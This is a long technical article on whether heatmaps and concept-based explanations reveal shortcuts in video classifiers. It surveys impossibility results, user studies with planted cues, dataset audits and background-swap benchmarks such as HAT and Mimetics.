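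| Groups removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.63% |
| Five most important | 41.88% |
| Five at random | 43.96% |
| Five least important | 46.25% |

Removing the least important groups caused 90% of the drop that removing the most important ones did. Removing the top five instead of a random five made a difference of only ten clips. Either the holes left by removal caused much of the drop, or the ranking missed a lot of what the network used. The ranking worked better on KTH, a collection of simple actions filmed against plain backgrounds, in a test that used larger pieces and fewer groups. Removing the top five groups lowered accuracy from 91.31% to 59.68%, while removing the bottom five lowered it to 71.73%.

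How a region is removed can also change which map looks better. Trędowicz and colleagues either filled the removed patches with the clip's average colour or dropped them from the network's input sequence. One setting in READ controls how strongly it suppresses patches on which the network's layers disagree. On Kinetics-400, weaker suppression improved the spatial maps' score when patches were filled and lowered it when they were dropped. We would like to test the network on footage of a real kitchen without pans, which neither method provides.

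Even if masking did no damage, one number per region can't describe how regions work together. Suppose two networks predict "woman" from the pans and an apron, but one needs both objects, while either is enough for the other.

| What is visible | Network that needs both | Network that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Pans and apron | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pans only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Apron only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |

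RISE's corrected score for the pans (visible minus hidden) is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the network that needs both cues and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the network for which either cue is enough. The apron also scores 0.3 in both networks, so the two heatmaps are identical. But removing the pans from the kitchen would lower the probability of "woman" to 0.3 in the first network and leave it at 0.9 in the second.

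SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features, also gives every feature here 0.3.

### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods has this kind of problem. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline, such as a black picture:

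$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of changes we are asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any of the ways we want to tell apart within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this last condition.

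Now take any two ways in which the output could depend on the feature within the range, for example "not at all" and "strongly". Somebody has to decide between them using only the scores for this input. Call the chance of a correct decision specificity for models of the first kind and sensitivity for models of the second, in each case for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

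Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to spurious features, where the question is whether the output changes at all when the feature changes.

Suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of a pan, which is 0.8 in the clip, and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at $f(0.8) - f(0)$. If two models both output 0.3 for a black pan and 0.9 for this one, the score is 0.6 in both. But one model's output may be flat around a brightness of 0.8 and the other's steep, so the score doesn't show how the output would change if the pan were slightly darker.

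The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In this example, the score shows exactly what would happen if the pan were black. The guarantee also has to hold for the worst model in a very large set, and trained networks may be easier to interpret. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients when the changes are small enough, because gradients measure steepness directly. It also doesn't cover RISE and Grad-CAM, because they aren't complete. That is little reason to trust them, since Bilodeau and colleagues say that establishing mathematically when masking methods are reliable "has remained elusive".

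They also tested ordinary networks, ten for each of eight datasets. They measured a feature's true effect by varying it by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on pictures. Each feature in the pictures was a single pixel, though. An object such as a pan covers thousands of pixels and may be easier to assess, so these experiments are weaker evidence about heatmaps of whole objects.

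Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly with changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random changes to one feature within a range $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and will never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. The method is reliable but quickly becomes expensive.

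### Is it really the pans?

A heatmap may highlight a pan when the model used the hand holding it. VideoMamba mixes each patch with the ones just before it in the sequence, and Trędowicz and colleagues calculate that this shifts the heat by 1.16 patches on average unless the heatmap method corrects for it. The frame is 14 patches wide, so the shift is about 8% of its width, enough to move heat from a hand to a pan handle.

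A heatmap with more accurate positions still wouldn't show what the model used, because a pan and its steel surface occupy the same pixels, and steam may be in front of both. Concept-based methods try to separate such causes by testing concepts instead of locations. Saha and colleagues adapted one of these methods, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), for video in their tennis experiment.

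To test steel pans, we would collect clips of steel pans and a set of random clips, run both through the network, and record the features in one of its layers. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the two sets of features. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, $v_c$, represents the concept. For each cooking clip, we compute how the score for "woman" would change if its features moved slightly in that direction. In Ji and colleagues' notation, this is

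$$I_c = \nabla p \cdot v_c,$$

where $p$ is the score as a function of the features. The concept's overall score is the share of clips for which $I_c$ is positive.

We could repeat this for enamel pans, empty hands, steam and steel sinks. If steel sinks raised the score for "woman" as often as steel pans did, and enamel pans didn't, the steel would be a better explanation than the pans. Clips of pans often contain hands, so the concepts can overlap. Saha and colleagues reduced this problem by separating each concept from the other concepts instead of from random clips. They also repeated their test with ten other random sets, because the procedure produces a direction even when the boundary doesn't separate anything meaningful.

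The weakness is that someone has to think of a concept, such as steam, before they can test it. Ji and colleagues avoid this by using software to find the concepts. The software cuts 200 training clips per action into pieces that follow objects through time, sorts similar pieces into 25 groups, and treats each group as a concept. A person then only has to look at the groups and say what they contain.

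The scores are easy to misread. For the action "bending back", the two highest-scoring concepts, at 0.94 and 0.89, showed body parts and bending. The two lowest, at 0.26 and 0.25, were mostly background, which Ji and colleagues describe as lacking significance. But a score of 0.25 means that the concept raised the network's score for the label in a quarter of the clips and lowered it or had no effect in the rest. The background may have mattered a good deal as evidence against the label. A concept that raised the label's score by a tiny amount in 94% of the clips would still get 0.94. The test also changes the features only slightly, so it doesn't show what the network would do if the pans were gone.

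Concepts can also describe movement. *TraCE* (2026) explains a classifier's labels through paths of motion, such as left to right, and checks these explanations by playing clips backwards or rotating them 90 degrees. The predicted direction changed as it should in 79.2% of the reversed clips and 63.1% of the rotated ones. Reversing a clip leaves a still background unchanged, so a classifier that relied on one could not have changed its predictions this way. But the percentages count predictions, so they are better evidence about the classifier than about its explanations.

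### Does one video speak for the model?

The heatmap might correctly show that the network used the pans in the onion clip, but that clip could still be an exception. For example, the network may use pans only when the cook is small or blurred.

Saha and colleagues illustrated Grad-CAM's limitations with a tennis map in which the heat was on the court. In another tennis clip from the same collection, READ highlighted the racket and the striking arm and left the court nearly blank. The clips, networks and methods all differ, so we can't tell which explains the contrast. But Layer-CAM, applied to the same clip and network as READ, highlighted scattered bits of the background, so changing the method alone can change where the heat falls.

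Looking at a few more clips helps only a little. If the heatmaps highlighted the pans in all five of five randomly chosen kitchen clips, the true share of such clips could still be as low as 55%, since at that share this result would occur about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Researchers also seldom choose the examples in their papers at random. Saha and colleagues point out that people can look through pictures in batches but that this is impractical for videos. A concept score is more useful here because it counts over many clips. For gender, though, those clips have to include men in kitchens, or we can't tell a cue for "woman" from a cue for anyone who cooks.

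### Why a sensible map is weak evidence

People tend to trust a heatmap if it highlights where they would have looked. So in Saenko's hypothetical kitchen example from the Boston University article, they would reject a correct map because it wouldn't highlight the woman.

The same judges would presumably approve of a faulty method that always highlighted the person, and so would never discover what the network had learned. Tests that score a map by whether it marks the right object have the same problem. In the results for VideoMamba, a fixed spot in the centre of the frame was on a hand or object 70% of the time, as often as integrated gradients and more often than Layer-CAM. Ji and colleagues take the agreement between their concepts and human understanding as confirmation that their method works, but it might equally mean that the method favours what people expect.

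Saenko's group developed the deletion test partly for this reason, but Saenko wouldn't say whether people or programs evaluate heatmaps better. A program doesn't have people's biases, but people have to use the explanations.

### What needs an intervention

For the onion clip, a masking map with its unscaled values can show how much the probability of "woman" fell when certain pixels were hidden with a particular filler. A gradient map can show how the score would respond to very small changes in the pixels. Both results apply only to this clip and do not yet establish how pans affect the model's predictions in general.

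To show that the model infers gender from pans, we would have to change the pans, for instance into paint buckets, while leaving the man unchanged, and see whether the model's answer changes from "woman" to "man". We should also change something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a chair, because the editing itself might affect the answer. Then we would need to repeat this for men and women in many kitchens.

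A heatmap is still useful for deciding what to change. If a kitchen contains ten objects and we don't know which of them matter together, there are 1,024 combinations of objects to keep or replace. If the map correctly narrows the objects down to the pans and the apron, only four combinations remain.

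## Whether people find a shortcut they did not suspect

In the kitchen case, Saenko's group suspected a shortcut before seeing any heatmap. They had read the captions, found that some were wrong, and wondered whether the pots and pans were the cause. So they knew which videos to examine (men in kitchens), which word to explain ("woman") and which objects to check for heat. Someone given only a trained captioning model and a folder of videos would know none of this. They would have to notice for themselves that heat on a pan is a problem, possibly in a clip with a correct caption.

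Success at confirming a suspected shortcut is weak evidence that people can discover an unknown one. Researchers have studied both tasks by planting a shortcut in a model and asking people to judge the model.

### Dogs on planted backgrounds

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each classifier, they looked at photos of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

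One classifier had learned from photos in which every breed had its own background. The beagles were in a canyon, the pugs on a highway and the Great Pyrenees in snow. The test photos had the same backgrounds. These are the average ratings for this classifier and a normal one, with three kinds of heatmap (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a photo):

| | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
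|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Classifier with planted backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty classifier much lower than the normal one with two of the methods, but slightly higher with integrated gradients. Most participants said the heatmaps for the faulty classifier didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some would still have sold it. They seem to have noticed something odd without being sure it mattered.

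They were much more decisive about a classifier trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Predicted labels are little help in finding a shortcut that still produces correct predictions. The classifier with planted backgrounds was probably right about most of the photos, because each dog was in front of the background that went with its breed.

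The heatmaps may not have caused the low ratings, since everyone saw them and a row of beagles in canyons looks suspicious even without them. A later experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group that saw only the predictions. The experiment had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious cues.

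Besides SmoothGrad, they tested concept scores (TCAV) and a method that lists the training photos that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
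| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty classifier one point lower than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating of 3 means "unsure", which would not be enough to stop a product launch. Only the group with both a warning and concept scores leaned towards rejecting the classifier. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, so this tested whether people could confirm a shortcut that was already suspected.

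The warning made no difference to the median for heatmaps. This doesn't fit well with the paper's main conclusion, that explanations can expose a visible cue if people know about it beforehand. That conclusion depends more on comparisons the researchers made by computer. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group and trained a network that relied on the tag. They then compared its heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones almost 0. The four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone looking for the tag could have found heat on it.

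Even then, heat on the tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. When Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test with dog photos, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal network that ignored it. A viewer who suspected the tag would have concluded that both networks relied on it.

They also compared the two networks' maps for pictures without a tag, which an unsuspecting person might look at. With three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that such maps wouldn't alert anybody. By their own rule of thumb, however, these scores indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a person with only one network has no normal version to compare it with.

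*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. Both papers could be right if the maps contain differences that a program can measure but a person wouldn't notice.

### Judging single predictions and comparing models

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked whether explanations help people tell a right prediction from a wrong one. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, covering four explanation methods, one of which was Grad-CAM. In one task, people saw a prediction with its heatmap and said whether they believed it. In the other, they saw four heatmaps of the same photo, each for a different label, and had to pick the one for the correct label. The researchers hid the names of the labels so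 that people had to use the maps. These are the results for Grad-CAM on photos of birds and on ImageNet:

| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct label when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the correct label when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on the four-way choice, so the heatmaps barely helped in the cases where people most needed them. For birds, people believed wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. Their participants also liked having explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points in low-risk settings and 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

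*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that such ratings are unreliable. The objection concerns methods that compare a picture with stored examples, and it has less force against the four-way choice, which has a correct answer. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that these studies were about errors rather than shortcuts, and a model can produce a correct caption by relying on a shortcut such as the pans.

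Selvaraju and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Grad-CAM. They asked 54 crowd workers to compare the reliability of AlexNet, an older image network, with that of the more accurate VGG16. Both networks had labelled all the pictures correctly, so the workers could judge them only by the maps. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG16 was clearly more reliable, the workers gave an average score of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

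People can sometimes pick the better of two networks when the predictions are identical. But the workers saw the two networks side by side, and nobody asked them what was wrong with the weaker one. Both heatmap methods also later failed the test with random weights. If the maps depend so little on what a network has learned, the workers may have been responding to something else, such as how crisp VGG16's maps looked.

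Other studies have had mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues found relevance maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures, which is roughly what DARPA wanted its teams to test. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that heatmaps helped people no more than similar training pictures did.

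### Finding a planted trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools expose planted faults. They gave ImageNet classifiers 12 hidden triggers, each of which tended to produce a particular wrong label. The triggers were small patches such as a smiley emoji, textures covering the whole picture, or ordinary objects. The trigger most like the pots and pans was a fork, which made the network more likely to output "cicada".

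The first test applied 16 heatmap methods to pictures that contained a trigger patch and measured how well each map matched the area of the patch. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. No people took part in this test, and it gave the methods an advantage, since in practice one wouldn't know which pictures contain the trigger.

The 1,000 people in the study used feature synthesis instead, in which a program constructs pictures that push the network towards a chosen label. This doesn't need a dataset that already contains the trigger. Each group of 100 people saw pictures from one of nine tools, or from all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools did well above that, but none of the tools got people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the textures.

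Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. The list of options also made the task easier, since someone who can pick "fork" out of eight candidates might never have thought of it unprompted, and someone checking a kitchen video has no such list. However, 12 triggers and one type of survey are a small basis for general conclusions. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) similarly warns that current evaluations across the field might not transfer to real use.

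### Why an unsuspected cue is easy to miss

The simplest reason is that people look at few maps. Suppose a shortcut decides the label in 2% of videos, and somebody examines the heatmaps of 50 videos chosen at random. On average, one of the 50 will be a shortcut case, but the probability that none of them is equals

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

If a shortcut appears in 2% of videos, a reviewer would need to sample 149 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one that shows it. A single case is also easy to dismiss as a noisy map. If a reviewer needs three cases to notice a pattern, the chance of finding three or more among 50 videos is only about 8%.

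This assumes that the viewer recognises every case. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding nothing in 50 maps rises from 36% to 61%. Expecting even half would be optimistic, given how people did in the studies with planted cues.

A shortcut is especially hard to recognise when the cue is a good reason for another part of the caption. If a heatmap for "A woman is cooking" is red on the pans, most people would think it sensible, because pans are good evidence of cooking. They would need a separate map for "woman" to see whether the model uses the pans to predict that word too. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map for the label that the cue favours, on an input that contains the cue. A map for "man" in a workshop clip meets neither condition, so it could look fine even if the model describes every cook as a woman.

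Some cues have no specific location in the frame. For example, most of the cooking clips in a dataset might come from one website that converts videos to 25 frames per second, while the other clips have 30. A video classifier could then learn to recognise "cooking" from how far things move between frames. The heatmap would probably highlight whatever was moving, such as the cook's hands, and would look like evidence of a good classifier. Similarly, if the classifier relied on camera shake, the heatmap might highlight edges throughout the frame, and if it relied on a colour tint, the heatmap might highlight any large surface.

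Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps on still images. When they trained a network to rely on a blurred background instead of a hospital tag, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map fell from 0.65–0.81 to 0.13–0.21. A cue like frame rate may be even harder to see in a heatmap because, unlike background blur, it has no location in the image.

### How to improve the odds

People have used heatmaps to find shortcuts they did not suspect. Nobody seems to have suspected the gel in the zebrafish videos before Breier and Onken made their maps. But the tail was in the same place in every clip, so heat in the corner obviously meant the classifier was using something other than the tail.

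Somebody who browses kitchen clips doesn't have this advantage, but they can start with the model's mistakes. Suppose a model misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 videos, and a shortcut determines the prediction for 200 of the 10,000, half of which are wrong. Then 100 of the 1,000 mistakes, or 10%, are shortcut cases. Fifty randomly chosen mistakes will include five shortcut cases on average, and the probability of including none is only 0.5%.

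Looking at mistakes is better than looking at random videos only if the shortcut is wrong more often than the model usually is. In the invented kitchen data, where 90% of the cooks are women, always answering "woman" is wrong only 10% of the time. If a shortcut like that decided the 200 videos, it would cause 20 of the 1,000 mistakes, or 2%, which is the same share as among random videos. Sorting the mistakes by which word the model confused with which would help, because it would group all the men described as women, and somebody might then notice the kitchens without a heatmap.

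Another option is to group similar heatmaps and look at a few from each group, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane shortcut they had missed when checking by hand. Software that finds concepts automatically should also help, but it can only find what it can separate from the rest of the picture. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of one such method, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

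A language model could also describe the hottest region of each map, and a program could then count the words across thousands of descriptions. If "stove" appeared in a third of the descriptions for "woman", that would be worth investigating. This method would work best for objects with ordinary names. In the frame-rate example, the description would be "a person's hands", and the count would wrongly suggest that the classifier wasn't using a shortcut.

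### Auditing the dataset before training

A shortcut depends on a correlation in the training data, so we can look for the correlation before training a model. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes a way to do this for medical images by rating each recorded attribute, such as the type of scanner, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is whether a model could recover the attribute from the image. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it has both.

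In the notation of information theory, the utility of an attribute $A$ for a label $Y$ is

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Take the invented kitchens with 90 women and 10 men, and add 80 men in workshops. There are now 90 women and 90 men, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing whether the scene is a kitchen or a workshop removes 0.74 of that bit, which is a very high utility. Kitchens are also easy to detect, so this attribute should be near the top of anybody's list. The name of the account that uploaded a clip might be just as informative, but a model can't use it unless it leaves some trace in the video, such as a watermark.

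Based on hundreds of trained models, *Data AUDIT* reports that its method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, a version that isn't limited to one type of data or task. G-AUDIT plots every attribute by detectability and utility, and the results serve as hypotheses about which attributes are risky.

Audits like these are well suited to finding cues that heatmaps miss. Frame rate, resolution and camera model are often stored with a video file, and a program can test them all even if nobody suspects any of them. Pans aren't in the file's metadata, so somebody would have to label them or run an object detector first. An audit also can't show whether a particular model uses a cue, because the model may rely on better evidence instead. In the COCO photos, for example, removing the background hardly affected the gender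 classifier.

Another approach is to examine a trained network's internal features for signs of a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 detection methods for medical images and finds that agreement among them is more reliable than any single method. On synthetic data with no shortcut, three methods falsely detected one, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these errors. This rule also reduces sensitivity, and would have missed the weakest planted effect, which only five methods detected.

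Even without knowing which cue a model relies on, we can sometimes estimate how much the cue inflates its test accuracy. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* analysed 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart recordings and written summaries. The usual way of testing overestimated accuracy on data from elsewhere by 20% on average, which the paper attributes to hidden biases in the datasets. Its method measured these biases and predicted accuracy on outside data to within 4% on average. A hospital could use such an estimate to decide that a model isn't ready, but its engineers would still have to identify the cue to remove.

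## Measuring reliance on background by swapping it

An audit can show that the training data link kitchens with "woman", and a heatmap can suggest that a model uses the link. To measure how much the background affects a model's answers, researchers use a swap test. They cut a person out of one video, paste them into a scene from a video with a different label, and run the classifier on the result. If they paste a violinist onto a baseball field, "playing violin" is the person's label and "playing baseball" is the background's. Over thousands of clips, they calculate the percentage in which the model predicts the person's label and the percentage in which it predicts the background's.

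### How HAT builds its videos

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, automated this test with the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT). They applied it to the validation clips of Kinetics-400.

HAT makes a background-only video by using one network to mark the pixels that belong to a person and another to fill those pixels with plausible scenery. It makes a human-only video by replacing everything except the person with the average colour of the whole dataset, because the average colour of one clip could reveal the scene, such as green for a sports field. To make a swapped video, HAT pastes the person from one clip onto the background-only version of another.

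Chung and colleagues kept only clips in which people filled 5% to 50% of every frame, which left 5,631 of 19,877. They tested 74 published classifiers on these clips. When they replaced each background with one from a random other class, the classifiers predicted the person's action in 16.8% of clips on average and the class the new background came from in 29.5%.

They also varied how much the new background resembled the old one, using a scene classifier to compare the settings of all 400 actions. These are the results for SlowFast, a 3D convolutional network, in its ResNet101 version:

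| Source of the new background | Predicted the person's action | Predicted the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | 69.6% | – |
| An action with similar settings | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| A random other action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| An action with very different settings | 15.4% | 40.0% |

The person is equally visible in all four rows, so the fall from 69.6% to 15.4% must come from the background.

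Removing the person reduced accuracy much less than removing the scene. On background-only videos, the classifiers kept about 70% of their original accuracy. On human-only videos, they kept about 30% and were right roughly 20% of the time. The 70% figure alone wouldn't show that a classifier ignores people, since the person and the scene might each be enough for the right label. In a swapped video, the person and the scene suggest different labels, so the classifier's answer can match only one of them.

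### Mimed actions

One can also test a classifier on real videos that lack the usual context. For *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, such as playing an invisible violin. They searched for words like "miming" and "imaginary" in several languages, then watched videos to find more. They kept only clips in which a human observer could recognise the action.

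A 3D convolutional network that scored 74.5% on Kinetics scored 8.6% on videos of mimed actions. It labeled a video of someone miming playing the piano on a cloth-covered table as "massaging back", presumably because the table looked like a massage table.

Missing context doesn't fully explain the low score. Weinzaepfel and Rogez also tested a network that uses body-pose features, and it scored only 14.2%. Mime artists exaggerate their movements, and Kinetics has separate labels for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when no food is present. When the researchers trained the pose network on just the 50 mimed actions instead of all 400, its score rose to 25.1%.

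The differences between groups of clips are better evidence:

| Mimed clips | Ordinary network | Pose network |
|---|---|---|
| All 713 | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| No relevant object or scene | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Actions with a large object, such as a guitar | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| Actions with a small object or none | 11.2% | 9.0% |

The ordinary network did worst on actions that normally involve a large object or a scene that helps identify the action. It did better than the pose network on actions like brushing teeth, where hands hide most of the object anyway.

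*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) criticizes *Mimetics* as a test because researchers can't precisely adjust the amount of context in its clips, and because newer models may have trained on the clips, which come from YouTube.

### Could the editing cause the errors?

A pasted person may have a missing arm, the wrong lighting or a visible outline, and the filled-in scenery may be blurred. The 74 classifiers predicted neither the person's action nor the background's in 53.7% of the swapped clips, so the editing might well have disrupted their predictions.

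The same-action swap serves as a control because it involves the same cutting and pasting. SlowFast scored 69.6% on those clips, against 78.1% on the original validation set. But it also scored 56.1% on backgrounds with nobody in them, so it could have done fairly well on the same-action clips even if the pasted person were hard to recognise. The control is therefore better evidence that the scenery stayed recognisable after the editing than that the person did.

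Chung and colleagues also found that classifiers with higher person accuracy on the swapped clips tended to score higher on *Mimetics*, whose videos have no seams. This supports using HAT to rank classifiers, but it doesn't show that 16.8% is the right level, because seams could lower every classifier's score by a similar amount.

The treatment of objects seems a bigger problem than the seams, because HAT counts anything a person is holding as background. If it cuts out somebody drinking coffee, the mug stays behind and the person appears in the new scene lifting an empty hand. The mug may also remain in the background used for another clip and lead the classifier to predict "drinking coffee" there. A mug is valid evidence for that label, so some of the 29.5% doesn't reflect a shortcut.

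Accuracy was about 20% on the human-only videos, which show the person on a plain colour, and only a little lower, at 16.8%, with a conflicting scene. The comparison is rough because the sets of clips differ, but low person accuracy seems to come mostly from how little a classifier can do with a cut-out person. The background error of 29.5% is the clearer sign of background bias. A classifier guessing at random among 400 labels would pick the background's label 0.25% of the time.

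Scores also depend on how people are removed from the video. Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered people with grey boxes instead of filling in scenery, and their network kept 52% of its accuracy (falling from 74.5% to 38.7%), compared with about 70% for the classifiers in HAT. The code released by Chung and colleagues fills in scenery with a different program from the one used in their paper, so new scores may not match the published ones exactly.

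### Newer models and the format of the question

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in the workshop paper *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used HAT to compare three kinds of model. Slow-Only is an ordinary video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 match pictures with text, so they received only the middle frame of each clip and chose the label whose wording best fit it. InternVL3 is a family of video language models.

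Zhou and colleagues tested the first three with all 400 Kinetics labels. They then gave all the models a multiple-choice question with five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. The last column is the remainder.

| | Person's action | Background's action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 400 labels** | | | |
| Slow-Only | 11.71% | 26.24% | 62.05% |
| CLIP | 4.32% | 15.07% | 80.61% |
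| SigLIP2 | 4.06% | 20.01% | 75.93% |
| **Five options** | | | |
| Slow-Only | 35.81% | 55.41% | 8.78% |
| CLIP | 29.25% | 53.66% | 17.09% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 15.63% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.29% | 48.84% | 10.87% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.73% | 48.39% | 5.88% |

With five options, InternVL3-78B has a background error of 48.39% and Slow-Only has 55.41%, so the language model is somewhat less biased. The same Slow-Only model has a background error of only 26.24% when it chooses from 400 labels, but that figure isn't comparable with InternVL3-78B's. The shorter list raises the error because it removes nearly all the other wrong answers, such as a third sport played on the same kind of field, and because random guessing picks each option 20% of the time instead of 0.25%. On *Mimetics*, the switch to five options also raised Slow-Only's score from 6.31% to 57.64%.

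*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses HAT's name for background error but defines it as a share of wrong answers only. By that definition, Slow-Only's background error of 26.24% would be 29.7%.

The averages hide large differences between scenes. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP predicted the person's action in 3.64% of clips and the weather forecast in 89.09%, which is consistent with 2 and 49 clips out of 55. CLIP's background error was also high for "decorating the christmas tree" (75.38%) and "cleaning toilet" (68.09%). It was zero for "playing clarinet", which people do in many places, but CLIP still predicted the person's action in only about 11% of the clips with clarinet backgrounds. A model can therefore have zero background error because the scene isn't distinctive, rather than because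 it relies on the person.

The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 scored 5.44 points higher on person accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter version, but its background error was only 0.45 points lower. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from clips on which the smaller model had chosen an unrelated option. HAT's results for pretraining are similar. One classifier's person accuracy rose from 17.9% to 22.1% after pretraining on a very large video collection, but its background error also rose, from 31.6% to 32.7%.

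Giving InternVL3 more frames raised person accuracy and lowered background error, which makes sense because movement is only visible across frames. Chung and colleagues had found a hint of this in ordinary classifiers. One design trained with eight frames per clip kept 67.9% of its accuracy on background-only videos, only slightly less than the 69.4% it kept when trained with three.

### What reduced the background errors

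As remedies, Zhou and colleagues trained new versions of Slow-Only from scratch on the 50 actions in *Mimetics*, which they call Kinetics-50. The simplest version blacks out everything except the person, in both training and testing. Two others process the original clip in one branch and the cut-out person in another, then either add or stack the two branches' features partway through the network. In the fourth, the network learns a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 for each clip, then multiplies the features on the person by $1 + \alpha$ and those on the background by $1 - \alpha$.

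They also trained every version on twice as much data, where the added half consisted of the same people pasted onto unrelated photos of places. Each cell gives the score without and then with this augmentation:

| | Person's action (swap) | Background's action (swap) | Kinetics-50 accuracy | *Mimetics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 9.62 → 14.73 | 23.42 → 14.41 | 49.93 → 46.56 | 6.87 → 10.24 |
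| Person only | 23.34 → 21.89 | 2.09 → 2.17 | 23.46 → 23.26 | 9.54 → 9.82 |
| Two branches, added | 12.76 → 24.27 | 20.36 → 7.65 | 52.15 → 39.72 | 7.85 → 9.12 |
| Two branches, stacked | 12.80 → 23.18 | 19.80 → 8.57 | 51.51 → 42.98 | 8.28 → 10.94 |
| Learned weighting | 12.80 → 22.54 | 19.64 → 1.85 | 52.03 → 23.86 | 7.85 → 10.10 |

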